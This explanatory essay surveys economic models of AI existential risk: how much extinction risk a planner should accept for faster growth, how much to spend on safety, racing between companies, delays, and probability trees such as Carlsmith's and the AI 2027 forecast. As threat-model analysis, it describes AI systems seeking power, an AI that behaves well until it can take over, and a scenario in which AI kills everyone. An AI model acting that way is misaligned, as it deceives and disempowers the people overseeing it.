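In the paper's main example, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% after a takeover, and the discount rate is 3%. The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if θ is 2. If θ is 0.7, welfare with AI is infinite, so the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. One sentence in the paper misprints the figure for θ = 1.5 as 0.0028%, but the table gives 0.0028 as a fraction, and the later discussion uses 0.28%.

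The planner worries less about extinction if it comes later. With θ at 1.5, they would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided extinction was at least 196 years away. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after 196 years accounts for only about 0.28% of the value of the future, so this is equivalent to the earlier limit. If the danger is an AI that turns out not to be corrigible 50 years after the takeover, the planner tolerates a 1.2% chance of it.

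The models justify much less risk when the danger grows with the economy. If the yearly hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with θ at 1.5 or 2 rejects the AI unless the link between the two is numerically indistinguishable from zero. If the hazard levels off at some maximum, a planner with θ at 1.5 accepts the AI only if that maximum is no more than about 0.009% a year. Both results assume that nobody acts to reduce the danger as it grows, whereas Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell let a richer society spend more on safety.

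In Growiec and Prettner's table, the effect of patience on the acceptable risk depends on the utility function. They write that more patient people would accept a higher immediate risk because they care more about the riches to come. This holds for log utility, where cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the limit from 45% to 88%. But when θ is 1.5, the same cut lowers the limit from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility then has a ceiling, and people growing richer at 1.75% a year eventually get close to it anyway, so patient people gain little from an AI that takes them there sooner.

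### Why two similar models disagree

With θ at 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% extinction risk for 10% growth, while Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a 0.001% risk for 30% growth. The models use the same family of utility curves and similar discount rates, and differ mainly in how they set the curve's height.

Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero where consumption is only just enough to keep a person alive. If C is present consumption as a multiple of that subsistence level, welfare when θ is 1.5 is

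W = 2[1/ρ − C^(−1/2)/(ρ + g/2)].

Setting C to about 47,000 reproduces the results in the table. Welfare is then 66.43 without AI and 66.62 with it, which gives the limit of 0.28% on acceptable extinction risk. The gain is small because people already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so AI can raise their utility only slightly.

For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, a C of 47,000 puts subsistence at one dollar a year, which nobody can live on. If C is 50 instead, subsistence is $940 a year, or about $2.60 a day, near the usual lines for extreme poverty. With θ at 1.5, welfare then rises from 59.4 to 65.1, and the acceptable risk is 8.8%, about 30 times higher.

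The next table extends this calculation, which is in neither paper. The last column sets the height of the curve as Jones does, by valuing a year of life at six years' consumption. Everything else follows Growiec and Prettner's main example.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Consumption is 47,000 times subsistence | Consumption is 50 times subsistence | A year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
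| 1 | 45% | 68% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% | 7.8% |

Once both models value life in the same way, most of the disagreement disappears. The limit of 7.8% when θ is 2 is close to Jones's 7.1% for infinite consumption.

A C of 47,000 also implies an enormous value of life. When θ is 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million to someone who consumes $40,000 a year. When θ is 2, it is worth nearly $1.9 billion. People who valued their lives that highly would hardly ever accept the risk of travelling by car. Growiec and Prettner's limits for a θ above 1 are therefore much too strict as a guide to what people would choose for themselves.

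Jones's method has a different fault. With θ at 2, his curve crosses zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means that anyone who consumes less would be better off dead, but billions of people live on less and want to go on living. His curve fits what Americans pay for safety, but it can't also describe the lives of the very poor. His suggestion that poor countries would take more risk relies on the part of the curve that fits worst. The value of a statistical life also comes from decisions about very small risks, like taking a slightly more dangerous job, and people might demand far more than it implies to accept a 5% chance of death.

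The highest acceptable risk also depends on how much AI raises growth. Cowen forecasts a rise from 2% to 2.5%. With a year of life worth six years' consumption and a discount rate of 3%, that would justify a risk of at most 2.4% if θ is 1, 1.3% if it is 1.5 and 0.8% if it is 2. Someone who expects so little extra growth can support going ahead only if they also think the danger is very small, or that AI will bring large benefits that growth figures leave out, such as cures. Cowen does think the danger is small, but the growth he forecasts would not by itself justify the risk if he is wrong.

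Assuming that some growth would happen anyway has a similar effect. In Jones's simplest model, consumption stops growing when people switch the AI off. Tom Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds 2% growth while the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. In one case the optimal period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer uses the AI at all. The change makes less difference when growth with AI is very fast.

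### The price of removing the risk

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much people should pay to make AI safe if nobody can stop its development. They use log utility, because with a higher θ their planner would either refuse the AI or pay almost everything. With growth at 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

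The economy is growing so fast that people would recover their original consumption in about seven years. The result also depends much less on the curve's height. If consumption is 50 times subsistence, the planner still gives up 75%.

Growiec and Prettner also claim that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even on the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who puts p(doom) below 0.01%. That comparison is misleading. In their illustration of LeCun's view, there is only a one in 200 chance that AI arrives and takes over, but they calculate the payment as if this had already happened. Once it has, the chance of extinction is about 2%, some 200 times LeCun's figure. For an immediate risk of 0.01%, the same method gives a payment of about 0.2% of consumption. That is still far more than the roughly $50 million they say the world spent on catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

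Willingness to pay is the most that complete safety would be worth, and it does not show that spending the money would achieve that safety. A planner might rightly spend much less if nobody knew how to achieve it.

### Where the probability comes from

Neither model can show how likely extinction is. Jones invents his annual risks. Growiec and Prettner choose values of p₁ to p₄ that reproduce well-known people's estimates, and they warn readers not to attribute the separate values to those people. So an optimist and a pessimist could accept every equation and still disagree about whether to build the AI.

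The models can at least show when that disagreement matters. In the last column of the table above, with θ at 1.5, someone who thinks the AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone should go ahead and someone who says 30% should refuse, so they need to argue about the probability. Someone who says 20% should also refuse, so the difference between 20% and 30% doesn't affect the decision.

Anyone comparing a forecast with a limit on acceptable risk needs to use the right probability. In Growiec and Prettner's illustration of the superforecasters' view, AI has a 20% chance of arriving, a 10% chance of taking over if it arrives, and a 19% chance of causing doom if it takes over, so p(doom) is only 0.38%. A government that compared the 0.38% with a limit of 8% would conclude that it could safely hand over control, when the same forecast implies a 19% chance of doom if it did, more than twice the limit.

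The chance of doom may also be connected to the size of the reward. Jones points out that an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is probably also the kind most able to kill people, so it would be a mistake to combine an enthusiast's growth figure with a risk estimate from somebody who expects AI to be weak. He has become more worried himself, and said in an interview with Stanford's business school that he is "more nervous than the average economist" about catastrophic risks (McDowell, 2026).

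The people who make the decision may not use a planner's figures. Growiec and Prettner expect them to be a few political leaders and company executives, and judge from these people's careers that they are exceptionally willing to take risks. Such people might also go ahead because they feared that a rival would. The log utility row could then be the best prediction of what they will decide, even if it is a poor guide to the right decision.

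### People who have not been born

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which could justify accepting less risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025) give a reason to consider it worse, which is that having children can partly make up for a person's own death, but nobody's children would survive an extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that extinction risk always belongs in the discount rate, while reproduction can offset some or all of the risk of individual death.

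A commenter on LessWrong's *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objects that the paper leaves out the main argument against extinction, the loss of a vast future. The objection is only partly fair, because Jones tests a case where the planner cares more about later generations. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when θ is 2. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does.

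But if AI also halves the death rate, the same concern for the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives great weight to the extra people. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, a planner who doesn't discount the future accepts a risk of up to 50%.

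The commenter also asks whether digital people would count. If they did, an AI that could create trillions of them would offer a benefit with no ceiling, because each new life would add as much welfare as the last. Caring about future people therefore doesn't automatically favour caution, because it makes extinction a greater loss but also makes a successful AI more valuable if the AI would lead to more people or longer lives. Concern for the future supports a low limit on extinction risk only if the planner believes that people could have most of that future without taking the gamble, either by doing without the AI or by waiting until it was safer.

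## Models of safety spending, delay and racing

The planners in Jones's and in Growiec and Prettner's growth models mostly choose whether to accept the risk from AI. In practice, people can also spend money on making AI safer, delay building it, or try to stop companies from racing each other. Each is worth doing only if it lowers the risk enough, and nobody has measured how much a dollar of spending or a month of delay lowers it.

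### Spending until the last dollar saves a dollar's worth of life

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much people should pay to reduce its dangers. He thought the question too open-ended for standard economics until he compared it with COVID-19. During the pandemic, Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones notes that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also imperfect because people knew that staying at home would slow a virus but don't know what would stop a misaligned AI.

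The value of a statistical life gives a better starting point. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. If the money removes the whole risk, that is about 5% of GDP a year when spread over 20 years.

To allow for money that removes only part of it, let y be income, x safety spending, p(x) the chance of extinction, and V the present value of the life people go on to live if they survive. The planner chooses x to maximise

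u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × V.

One more dollar of safety costs people the utility of a dollar's consumption, u′, and lowers the chance of losing V by −p′(x). They should keep spending until the two are equal:

u′(y − x) = −p′(x) × V.

In other words, they stop when the last dollar saves a dollar's worth of life. Jones rearranges this to give the share of income, s, that should go to safety:

s/(1 − s) = η × p × v.

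Here η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 180. With η at 0.01 and p at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

In the fuller model in his March 2025 draft, Jones sets the risk at 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, the planner spends 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

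| Assumption | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

The amount worth spending on safety can rise or fall as the spending becomes more effective, because people should buy little if it hardly works and don't need much if it works very well. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The average share was 8.1%, but in a third of the runs the planner spent nothing, because the risk was small or the spending ineffective.

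### A problem with the units

These shares look too high for the value of life Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' output and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. After discounting and allowing for people being ten years older, he values each life at roughly 120 years' consumption, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 of a year's consumption, and people would pay nearly four times that for it.

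The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The draft measures the cost of safety in decades of income but the value of life in years of income, which makes safety look ten times more valuable than it should. With both in years, the first dollar spent on safety in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of life, so the planner should spend nothing. Jones's 15.8% becomes the right answer for someone who puts the risk over the decade at 10%, roughly Hubinger's estimate, and his 8.3% for someone who puts it at 5%. If the risk is below about 2.4%, no spending is worthwhile.

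That threshold depends on a pessimistic assumption about how effective safety spending is. A year of American GDP is about $30 trillion, and Jones's formula makes the first billion dollars hardly more useful than the thousandth. When people have spent little on a problem, the best projects are often still unfunded, so the first billion may do more good than the formula implies.

A simpler test does not use the formula. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, easy to justify. Over ten years, that costs $1 trillion. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. Jones's baseline formula implies a reduction of only about 0.01 points, but $1 trillion of research could plausibly reduce the risk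 by more. If Americans valued foreigners' lives as highly as their own, the required reduction would be less than a twentieth as large.

Actual spending is far below any of these sums. DT Next, in an article on Jones's paper, puts it at 0.03% of what he said could be justified. If the justified amount is 1% of American GDP, actual spending is about $90 million a year. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims that spending is more than a thousand times too low, which implies less than $300 million a year on the same benchmark.

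Totals this small probably leave out most of AI companies' own spending. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a frontier company that normally puts 5% of its computing into safety research. With a $20 billion computing budget, that would be $1 billion a year. Safety spending is also hard to define, since research that makes a model follow instructions also helps to sell it. But even $10 billion across the industry would be only a tenth of the sum Jones calls easy to justify.

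### Growing out of danger

Societies might spend more on safety as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model this for dangerous technology in general, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. Their hazard rate is

m = k × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential output that people consume, k is a constant, and α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to each. People give up the rest of their potential output for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky products. Since consumption, C, equals A times x, the same formula can be written as

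m = k × C^β / A^(β−α).

For a given technology, the hazard rises with consumption and falls with safety effort. If β is larger than α, a society could also become safer by holding consumption steady and putting all its growth into safety.

At first people give up nothing for safety because they are poor enough to value extra consumption highly, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, they have more to lose and value another dollar less, so they begin to pay for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have found similar patterns in models of pollution.

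Whether the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of lasting depends on risk aversion, θ. When θ is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks exponentially, so the total risk is finite. When θ is exactly 1, the hazard shrinks too slowly, and when θ is below 1, it levels off above zero. In both cases, a catastrophe is eventually certain. In his original version of the model, Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew strongly with the size of the economy and safety research had rapidly diminishing returns.

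Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which θ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the present hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for good. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and consumption grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2% because people give up the rest for safety.

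Faster growth lowers the total risk in this example, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. Jumping ten years ahead would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping all progress today would keep the hazard at 0.1% a year forever, giving humanity only an even chance of lasting 700 years. In a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Cowen had commented on an earlier draft, and Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) called the new version "self-recommending". The paper models existential risk formally, but it assumes that technology can cause extinction and doesn't explain how.

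The conclusion changes if the danger comes from inventing things rather than from having them. If each invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, inventing the same things faster doesn't change the total risk, but stopping early reduces it. If rushing an invention makes it more dangerous, speed can increase the total risk, unless it also leads people to take enough extra care.

Faster technological progress can also be harmful when safety depends on how much time has passed. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, protective tools and policies improve with time, however fast the dangerous technology advances. Humanity has a chance of surviving only if that technology grows slowly enough.

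This matters for AI because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up all technology together. A company that trains a stronger model sooner doesn't also speed up laws, inspections or the slower parts of alignment research. They say explicitly that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because richer people choose stricter rules, so the result doesn't support faster growth without rules.

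### Waiting to find out

Going slowly may also let people learn whether a technology is harmful before they depend on it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot then switch back.

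In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if it is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each quiet year is therefore mildly good news. By Bayes' rule the chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when

gain from a year's use > chance of disaster that year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

Suppose the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, half the sectors that adopt it would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under the rule, the first sectors would switch after about 18 years and the last after about 40. Without the danger, every sector would switch almost immediately.

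If the new technology raises growth to 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because the distant future becomes so valuable that losing a few years at the start matters less. This holds only when the damage exceeds what the sector produces. For smaller harms, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

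Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they could learn only by using it, they would learn nothing during a general delay, and it would make more sense to try the technology first where it could do little harm. A misaligned AI might also behave well until it was strong enough to take over, so years without a disaster would be weaker evidence that it was safe. The disasters in the model leave people alive to deal with them, whereas extinction can't be reversed in any sector, which strengthens the case for waiting but makes learning from mistakes impossible.

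Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also start with the wrong uses, since the most harmful ones can be the most profitable, as when a social media platform earns money from disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each use according to its expected harm to other people, or barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has a good record.

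### Why companies race

Competition makes the problem worse. The following game uses invented numbers. Two companies compete for a $100 billion market, and each can be careful or fast. If they choose the same speed, they split the market. If only one is fast, it gets $80 billion and its rival gets $20 billion. Each fast company adds a 2% chance of extinction, which would cost each company's owners $500 billion and everybody else $100 trillion. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, after subtracting expected losses.

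| Choices | Company A | Company B | Expected loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A fast, B careful | 70 | 10 | 2,000 |
| A careful, B fast | 10 | 70 | 2,000 |
| Both fast | 30 | 30 | 4,000 |

Whatever B does, A earns $20 billion more by being fast, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and earn $30 billion each, although each would have earned $50 billion if both had been careful.

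Going fast wins a company $30 billion in sales. Extinction would cost it $500 billion, so it would accept any extra extinction risk below 6%. A planner wouldn't accept any extra risk for those sales, because they only move from one company to the other. Even if speed also brought customers $100 billion in earlier benefits, the planner would accept an extra risk of only about 0.1%. The companies would accept about sixty times as much risk because nearly all of the loss is an externality.

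An agreement between the companies might not be enough. If racing enlarged the market to $150 billion, each would expect $55 billion from racing and $50 billion from being careful, so they would agree to race, even though people outside the agreement bear most of the risk. A court can't make a company pay after an extinction, so a tax or rule has to apply beforehand. Jones suggests taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety. The tax would slow careful and careless companies alike, but it would pay for research that neither has enough reason to fund.

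Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, finds that a team with a large enough lead can sometimes take as much care as a planner would want and still win. But the lead has to be secure, and companies often build one by racing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic, which hopes to set an example of responsible practice that others will copy, also encourages them to race by pushing towards superintelligence.

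### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no specific incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

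In the game's terms, Anthropic chose to be more careful without a promise that its rivals would do the same. That is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of racing, but outsiders can't easily check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date. The announcement was also only partly new, since Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month.

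A six-week gap in one company's training schedule may have little effect on the danger. Other companies carry on training, so the gap won't necessarily delay dangerous AI by six weeks.

How people use a delay matters more than how long it lasts. Gan estimates what a longer delay could achieve in a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe over that period. A regulator wants to hold the risk near 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year. To meet that risk limit, safety research has to halve the danger of the final model almost six times. If the company devotes all its computing to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. At that rate,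 six weeks spent only on safety research would reduce the danger by 28%.

Those rates are guesses, and Gan's main point is that nobody knows the true ones. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep both promises. In one plan he studies, the company does the safety research first and then follows the normal development schedule after a delay. By then it has more chips, so it can keep to that schedule with a smaller share of them and use the rest for safety. Even at the lowest research productivity for which the plan works, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, though customers lose 13% of the value of five years' AI services. The monthly limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a company that ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe.

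### Rivals abroad and lost benefits

The usual objection to a delay is that China would take the lead. Suppose AI built by a careful American company would have a 5% chance of causing doom, AI built by a less careful foreign rival would have a 20% chance, and the rival has a 10% chance of getting there first. The overall risk is 6.5%. If a delay allows safety research that lowers the American risk to 3%, but doubles the rival's chance of getting there first, the overall risk is 6.4%, which is barely lower. If the research lowers the American risk only to 4%, the delay raises the overall risk to 7.2%.

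The answer therefore depends on how much of its lead the United States would lose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. They would have less to learn from if American companies made slower progress or held back new releases, so China wouldn't gain a month for every month of American delay. The article predicts that limits on computing or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens the objection to a short delay more than the objection to a long one.

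Delay also postpones cures and other benefits. About 1% of people die each year in Jones's growth model, and AI might halve that. If so, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of an extra 0.5% of the population. A planner who counts every life equally should accept the delay only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% needs the delay to remove just over a twentieth of it, but somebody who puts it at 0.1% should reject the delay, because even eliminating the risk would not be enough. The loss from delay would be smaller if the planner counted years of life instead of lives, since many of those who die are old.

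Delaying only the most dangerous work would also cost less. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that slowing frontier AI development would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. If AI that automates its own research crosses a danger threshold, they want companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer and spreading the benefits of existing AI. They would start preparing now because governments can't yet carry out such a policy.

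## Probability trees and scenario forecasts

Any calculation of how much risk to accept, or how much to spend on reducing it, needs an estimate of the probability of doom. Some rationalist forecasters estimate it by breaking the path to doom into steps and assigning a probability to each. Others describe the future they expect, year by year, and use a model to set the dates.

### Carlsmith's six steps

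A probability tree multiplies the chances of steps that all have to happen. If there is a 50% chance of rain, and a 20% chance that the roof leaks when it rains, the chance that it rains and the roof leaks is 10%. The 20% has to be the chance of a leak *given* rain, not the chance on an average day. Growiec and Prettner's formula for p(doom) is a small probability tree.

The best-known probability tree for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The paper considers AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. It estimates the chance that, by 2070, such systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how valuable humanity's future could be.

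| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
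| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Modest increases in the probabilities of the first five steps, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to double the original estimate.

The tree helps show where people disagree. The fourth step requires a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the fifth step is a large jump from there. Carlsmith expects people to respond to early failures with recalls, laws and perhaps treaties, much as accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. But hidden misalignment or competition between companies could defeat those efforts. He combines all these considerations in a single estimate of 40% for the fifth step.

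A planner can also compare the tree's result with a limit on acceptable risk. If people can build these systems and have strong reasons to, the remaining four steps give a 9.9% chance of catastrophe. In the version of Growiec and Prettner's model where a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the planner would accept that risk at θ = 1.5 but not at θ = 2.

### When the steps share a cause

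Suppose doom requires six steps and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all six is 0.8^6, or 26%. Now suppose there is an even chance that alignment is so hard that every step is certain, and an even chance that it is easier and every step has a 60% chance. Each step still averages 80%, but the chance of all six is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6^6 = 52%.

In the second case, each step that happens is evidence that alignment is hard, so the forecaster should raise the probability of the next step before multiplying. The table shows the result if the forecaster doesn't.

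| Step | Correct chance, given the earlier steps | Running product | Running product if the forecaster keeps using 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 85% | 68% | 64% |
| 3 | 89% | 61% | 51% |
| 4 | 93% | 56% | 41% |
| 5 | 95% | 54% | 33% |
| 6 | 97% | 52% | 26% |

Critics think that long probability trees understate the risk. Each probability in Carlsmith's tree is conditional on the earlier steps, so the tree doesn't assume independence. But he warns that people find it hard to imagine what they would believe once those steps had come true. They may also be reluctant to give any step a 97% chance, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. Yudkowsky calls the general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the numbers to be consistent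 with his earlier estimate, and he doubts that the shorter version removes much bias.

Steps can also depend on each other in ways that make people safer. If a trillion-dollar disaster frightened governments into strict controls, the fourth step would make the fifth less likely. Ignoring a shared cause can also exaggerate the danger when a forecaster breaks survival, rather than doom, into steps. If people survive only when six independent safeguards all hold, and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance of doom is 74%. If the safeguards share a cause as the steps did above, the chance of doom is 48%.

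The example also shows why critics call a single figure like Carlsmith's 5% falsely precise. The same six averages are compatible with both 26% and 52%, and nobody has data to show which is right. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

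### Carlsmith's tree as software

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turned Carlsmith's probability tree into an interactive model, as part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project. Users enter their own six probabilities or choose those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The software multiplies them and combines the result with an "outside view", the user's judgment of broader considerations, such as what usually happens when a more intelligent species appears. Users also set the weight of each. If the tree gives 10% and the outside view 2%, a simple weighted average is 6% with equal weights and 8% if the tree gets three times the weight of the outside view.

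The median reviewer's answers implied a 9.15% chance of catastrophe, though a few reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps at all. Martin and colleagues also fitted curves to the spread of opinion, and one of their charts implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1%. The two results are hard to reconcile. The likely reason for the gap is that the software fits a separate curve to each of the six questions, which brings back the independence problem. The software can then combine one reviewer's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about takeover, and a single low answer is enough to make the product of all six small.

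A forum writer called Froolow had already found that adding uncertainty to each of Carlsmith's figures lowers the estimated risk, and the MTAIR model reproduces the effect. But whether uncertainty lowers or raises the estimate depends on the number of steps. If the middle estimate for each step stays fixed while the uncertainty around it grows without limit, the average for each step approaches 50%. Six steps then give 1.6%, about a third of Carlsmith's 5% estimate, while his three-step version of the same argument gives 12.5%, more than double that estimate.

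Participants in a workshop on the model also objected that some routes to doom don't fit its steps. An AI that took power through manipulation and economic pressure might not do a trillion dollars of visible damage first. A gradual loss of control might not involve an AI seeking power. Carlsmith acknowledges that catastrophe could happen without all six of his premises being true, so his estimate is a lower bound if the individual figures are right.

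Martin and colleagues hoped that a shared model would help opponents talk to each other. They cite an earlier model that helped 20 of 22 organisations, including oil companies and environmental groups, agree on what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Those groups could inspect the platforms they disagreed about, which is not possible with a future AI catastrophe.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later examined the support for several claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter, describes AMTAIR, a project to extract probability trees automatically from written arguments. This could save the months Carlsmith spent building his tree by hand, but it wouldn't improve the probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is part of a newer line of work that also covers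 narrower harms such as cyberattacks, where past incidents provide some data.

### AI 2027

A probability tree leaves out how one step leads to the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a dated story, in which AI automates coding during 2027, then takes over AI research and improves itself until it is superintelligent. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI kills everyone around 2030 to make room for its own infrastructure, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The "slowdown" ending is more hopeful, though not necessarily democratic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander expects successful alignment to leave power, by default, with a small group of technology executives and American officials.

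The title of AI 2027 misled many people about its forecast. 2027 was the most likely single year, but the median date was later because AI was much more likely to arrive decades late than decades early. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, had a median of 2028 for the point when AI begins to improve itself explosively, and his co-authors had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case, with about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast.

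In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, gives two reasons for writing a story. Readers can point to a particular event and explain why they expect something else, and a scenario feels more real to them than an abstract argument. Readers should be careful about the second effect, because details make a story more convincing but less likely to be entirely right. A story with twenty independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of being right about all of them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller.

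### The curve behind the dates

The scenario also has a published model to support its dates. One version uses the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Time horizons had been doubling at regular intervals, but the model gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last.

The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the equations behind this. The problem is easiest to see in an example. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r less time than the one before, n doublings take

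D × (1 − (1 − r)^n)/r months.

With D at 6 and r at 10%, infinitely many doublings take 60 months. An AI that starts with one-hour tasks reaches 2,000-hour tasks, about a year's work, after 41 months. An AI that starts with one-second tasks gets there after 55 months. With steady six-month doublings, the two would take 66 and 137 months. The accelerating curve therefore makes the AI's present ability matter much less, which is strange for a forecast that is supposed to depend on it.

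Some acceleration is plausible, since a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one. But the amount has to be estimated from data, and small differences in the curve produce very different dates. One reader sympathetic to titotal, who wrote *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code.

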